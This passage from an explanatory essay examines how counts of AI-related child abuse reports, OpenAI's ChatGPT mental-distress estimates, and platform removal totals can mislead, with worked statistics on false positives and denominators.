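Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, and that the company is therefore giving outside evaluators deep access and letting them publish their conclusions. These concerns are a fair reason to keep a monitor's instructions secret, but they apply much less to the number of alerts that reviewers confirmed or the number of employee reports that the monitor matched.

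## What do counts of AI abuse and incidents support?

Most of the figures in the previous section are rates, so readers know roughly how much traffic each company examined. Public debate about AI abuse relies more on totals, such as the number of reports a hotline received in a year. A total has no denominator, and it depends on the decisions of everyone who handles a case before the total is published.

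### From the harm to the published total

Suppose a company stores 100 million files, and 10,000 of them show child sexual abuse. The company scans half of its files with a tool that catches 80 percent of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the harmless ones. This produces 4,000 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones. The company reports all 9,000 to a hotline, which adds them to its annual total. Each later row of the table changes one thing about this process but keeps the number of abusive files at 10,000.

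| Process | Reports in the total |
|---|---|
| As described | 9,000 |
| The company scans all of its files | 18,000 |
| It lowers the threshold, so the tool catches 90 percent of abusive files but wrongly flags 0.05 percent of harmless ones | 29,500 |
| People check every flag before the company reports it | 4,000 |
| The company sends one report per account, with two flagged files per account on average | 4,500 |

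The largest total is also the least accurate, since about 85 percent of those 29,500 reports are false alarms.

Companies do change how much they scan. In late 2020, they were unsure whether EU law still allowed them to look for abuse material. Reports from accounts in the EU fell by 58 percent in 18 weeks, according to *EU Failure on Child Safety*, a campaign page from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline. The IWF warns that a fall in reports does not mean a fall in abuse. By the same reasoning, a rise may only mean that companies have scanned more.

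New laws can also change a total. In the United States, companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, a hotline run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). In 2024, Congress extended this duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement. According to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025), the new law prompted a rise in trafficking reports from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, or about tenfold. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a full-year rise of 323 percent, or about fourfold. The full-year rise is probably smaller because many companies had already started to comply by late 2024.

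A single company can change the national total. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 submitted reports in 2025, and five companies sent more than three quarters of those reports.

Here too, the total depends on whether one counts accounts, images or unique images. Amazon reported 21,437 images from its photo storage service in 2025, but they came from 3,069 accounts. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC that year were unique, and images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

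### AI-related reports to NCMEC

NCMEC has counted reports connected with generative AI since 2023. It received 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024. The published figures for 2025 have changed several times:

| Published | Period covered | AI-related reports |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | First half of 2025 | 485,000 |
| September 2025 | First half of 2025 | 440,419 |
| January 2026 | All of 2025 | More than 1 million |
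| April 2026 | All of 2025 | 1.5 million |
| Later in 2026 | All of 2025 | More than 400,000 |

The latest full-year figure is about as large as the figures first published for the first six months, and most of the confusion came from one company and one checkbox.

Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC's reporting form has a single box labelled "Generative AI". Companies tick it for AI-generated pictures, but also for text prompts that ask for such pictures, attempts to upload known abuse images with a prompt, and old photographs found in training data. Amazon ticked it for 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the July figure.

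The New York Times published that figure under a headline about AI-generated images of abuse "flooding the Internet". According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper added a correction a day later saying that the reports also included attempts to create material. The correction didn't mention training data. When NCMEC released its own half-year figures in September, one of its senior officials said the statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm".

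The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a January 2026 Bloomberg investigation, quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that none of the company's reports of such material concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had scanned pictures and videos, nearly all from outside sources, before using them to train its models. It compared a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file with a database of known abuse material. The spokesperson added that Amazon used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives.

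After Amazon filed 1,098,047 training-data reports for 2025, it had people review them, and they confirmed 4,376. The other 99.6 percent were false positives. Amazon (2026) gave the same numbers in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley and said it had retracted the false reports. Its total for the year, including its other services, fell from 1,120,171 suspected cases to 26,500 confirmed ones.

Amazon says it scanned billions of files. If that means two billion, its scanner wrongly flagged only about 0.05 percent of the harmless ones. But confirmed cases were so rare, at about two in a million files, that false alarms still outnumbered them by 250 to one.

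The low threshold also made sense for cleaning training data. A developer that discards a million harmless pictures out of billions loses very little, while a missed abuse image could end up in the training data. Amazon's mistake was to report the flagged images as suspected crimes without having anyone look at them first. NCMEC then counted those reports, and newspapers and politicians treated the count as a measure of AI-generated abuse.

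The old number was still cited after the facts behind it became public. In a March 2026 letter to NCMEC, Grassley (2026) wrote that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing" and cited the 440,419 reports from the first half of 2025. He also cited the Bloomberg investigation when asking about training data, but didn't connect it to that count.

### Correcting the count

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page of statistics, at first gave the 2025 total as 1.5 million and noted that 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon and contained no actionable information. NCMEC later changed the total to more than 400,000, without giving a reason on the page. The new total divides roughly as follows:

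| What the reports concern | Number |
|---|---|
| AI's role unknown | More than 200,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| Attempts to generate abuse material with an uploaded file and text prompts | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
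| Other uses, such as exploitation through chats | More than 3,000 |

So NCMEC can't tell how anyone used AI in about half of the reports. In its annual report, NCMEC adds up the second, third and fifth rows and says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse material. But 80 percent of those reports are in the second row, where the user had uploaded an existing file and the report contained no prompt showing what the user wanted the AI to do with it.

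The revised figures are better, but they still can't show how fast the problem grew. The total rose sixfold from 67,000 in 2024. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and the retraction covered only 2025. If the 67,000 includes all of those reports and nearly all of them were also false alarms, the rest of the industry's reports rose about elevenfold. Some of that growth in reports may still come from companies that started scanning or learned to tick the box.

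Finding that most reports in a count were false alarms doesn't show that the harm is rare, but some critics of the original headlines overcorrected. Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated abuse material were "very low-volume", partly because an NCMEC official had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". The official was probably talking about training data, because NCMEC's breakdown lists about 400,000 AI-related reports excluding Amazon's.

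The best evidence comes from NCMEC's staff, who looked at the files and classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies had marked only about 11,000 as AI-generated over the same period. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims of such material in 2024 and 2025. If the staff's labels are right, companies reported at least 158,000 AI-generated files in three years. The real number in circulation may be far higher, since a file enters this count only after a company or a member of the public finds and reports it.

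By November 2026, at least some of the press was reporting the revised total more carefully. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) notes that the total counts tips, not victims or images, and that many of the tips don't establish what AI had to do with the case.

### OpenAI's mental health estimates

OpenAI's estimates of mental distress among ChatGPT users have a clear denominator, the users active in a given week. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of these users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

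Journalists soon converted these percentages into numbers of people, which OpenAI had not done. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied that figure by the percentages to get about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. It also reported OpenAI's warnings that the estimates are rough and that the groups overlap, so adding the three numbers would count some people more than once.

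Other accounts were less careful. City AM's *ChatGPT* reported that 0.15 percent of users had "routine suicidal thoughts", although the estimate covers a single week and doesn't show whether the thoughts were routine. The Australian Psychological Society's headline, *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, described users as distressed when the estimate counted only possible signs of distress in their conversations.

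A weekly estimate is also easy to misread as an annual one. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the annual number would be 560,000. If they were different people each week, it would be 29 million. OpenAI's figures don't narrow this range.

OpenAI gives no error rates or confidence intervals for the estimates, and doesn't say whether it corrected them for classifier mistakes. If 0.07 percent is a raw flag rate, the true share depends on the error rates in the way described earlier:

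| Sensitivity | False positive rate per user | True share of users | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.14% | 1,120,000 |
| 70% | 0.03% | 0.057% | 460,000 |
| 70% | 0.06% | 0.014% | 110,000 |

False positive rates of this size are plausible, because false alarms add up over a user's messages as they do over the steps of an agent's run. Suppose the average user sends 20 messages a week, and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 50,000. About 0.04 percent of users would then be wrongly flagged each week. OpenAI estimated that 0.01 percent of messages were about psychosis or mania, so false alarms would make up a fifth of the flagged messages. They would account for more than half of the flagged users, though, because they would be scattered among many people, while someone in a real crisis would probably send several worrying messages.

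OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behavior change, and that later measurements may not be comparable with these. A higher figure next year would therefore not by itself show that more users were in distress.

OpenAI tested its new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, which it chose because models were likely to fail on them. The model complied with OpenAI's standards 91 percent of the time. OpenAI says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so we can't reliably estimate the number of bad responses a week by multiplying the remaining 9 percent by 1.2 million people, which would give about 108,000.

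OpenAI's systems detect signs of serious distress in roughly one in a thousand weekly users. With 800 million users, this would be a large group even if the estimate were several times too high. The estimates can't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, because some people in any population of that size are in crisis. Establishing a cause would require a comparison with similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

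### Removals, bans and confirmed cases

Online platforms often publish how much forbidden content they removed, and AI companies often publish how many accounts they banned. Suppose users post a million forbidden items on a platform every year, and the platform removes 500,000 of them one year and 900,000 the next. Removals rise by 80 percent, while the amount of forbidden content left on the platform falls by 80 percent. A reader who saw only the removal totals couldn't tell whether the platform had removed a larger share of forbidden content or users had posted far more of it.

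Removal counts measure what a company did. A company could also report what users still saw, which Pinterest measures by randomly sampling views. Ban counts are also ambiguous because one person can open many accounts, so a thousand bans may have stopped a thousand people or a single group.

The number of reports sent to NCMEC is also a kind of enforcement total. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* quotes NCMEC's complaint that many companies "regularly tout" how many reports they submit but don't disclose that millions of those reports lack basic information. Eight companies sent more than 17 million reports in 2025, 81 percent of the total. One of them, TikTok, sent over 3.6 million and, according to NCMEC, routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child exploitation.

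Counts of confirmed cases avoid false alarms. The IWF's analysts check each report before they count it. In 2025 they confirmed child sexual abuse in 312,030 reports, 7 percent more than the year before. This total is a sound lower bound, but a team that searched more of the web would have found more.

The IWF also counts AI-generated images. It found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The 40 percent in the headline compares six months with twelve. At the same pace, the 2026 total would be about 2.8 times the 2025 total. Both counts depend on where analysts look and how well they can recognize AI-generated images, and recognizing them may become harder as the images improve.

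Some counts come from reports by the people harmed. In the first half of 2026, children who used a British removal service reported 420 cases of imagery they believed to be faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These reports don't depend on a classifier, but they do depend on whether children know about the service, feel able to use it, and can tell that an image is fake.

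An incident usually enters an AI incident database only if a journalist covers it or someone submits it, so these databases miss harms that victims don't notice or that companies keep confidential. The number of entries therefore can't show how often AI systems cause harm, and a rise may reflect greater public interest in AI. A well-documented entry can still show that a particular kind of failure has happened.

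Published error rates would make enforcement totals easier to interpret. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. But a single accuracy figure is not enough. The keyword filter Wei and colleagues tested was highly accurate and still missed most toxic comments.

A rate based on appeals has different gaps. Suppose a platform automatically removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 users appeal, and the platform restores 1,000 posts. It could report an error rate of 1 percent of removals or 20 percent of appeals. Neither figure is the share of removals that were wrong, since many users with a good case never appeal. Both figures also leave out forbidden posts that the platform never removed.

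### When raw counts are useful

NCMEC has good reasons to publish raw counts. Someone has to process every report whether or not it describes real abuse, so the counts help with planning budget and staff. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports with 61.8 million files in 2025. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 14.6 million files that year, which is a direct measure of work done.

The number of reports can be a poor measure even of workload, because some reports take much more work than others. NCMEC's systems automatically recognize files that its staff have already labelled, and Amazon's 1.1 million reports contained too little information for anyone to investigate. Hours of staff time or the number of files awaiting review would be better measures.

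Reports that people have checked are much better evidence of urgent harm. Grassley's letter cites testimony from NCMEC that it received an average of more than 1,400 reports a day about children at imminent risk, or about 500,000 a year. NCMEC's annual report says it identified and escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025, or about 145 a day. The two numbers may reflect different periods or definitions, but a likely explanation is that far more reports arrive with a warning of danger than NCMEC judges to be urgent. The smaller number is the better guide to how many cases need immediate action.

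Counting identified victims does not require error rates. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who killed themselves after someone blackmailed them with sexual images. That is reason enough to act without an estimate of how common such blackmail is.

Raw counts can also reveal a new kind of harm early. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 3,000 reports about groups that pressure children into hurting themselves or others, over 125 percent more than the year before. NCMEC attributes the increase largely to better reporting by companies. The reports are therefore good evidence that such groups exist and target children, but weak evidence that their activity more than doubled.

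For some harms, a count is the best measure anyone can easily produce. Much of the abuse happens in private messages, and researchers can't draw a random sample of those and have people read them. A hotline that waited to publish until it knew the prevalence would probably publish nothing, and lawmakers would have less reason to fund it.

Counts are most reliable when they describe the reporting system itself. NCMEC found that the share of reports from the dating app Grindr that included any location information fell from 35 percent in 2024 to 4 percent in 2025. NCMEC had all the reports, so it didn't need to estimate the share. It gave the Senate figures like these, and an inquiry into eight companies followed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* describes the changes the companies have made since. Amazon now has people check what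 its scanner finds on the public web before reporting it, TikTok sends far fewer irrelevant reports, and Grindr has promised to resubmit about 54,000 old reports with better location information.

These improvements will also make the 2026 total hard to compare with earlier ones. Removing Amazon's false alarms would by itself lower the number of CyberTipline reports by about 5 percent. Grindr's resubmitted reports could raise the total, unless NCMEC counts each case only once.
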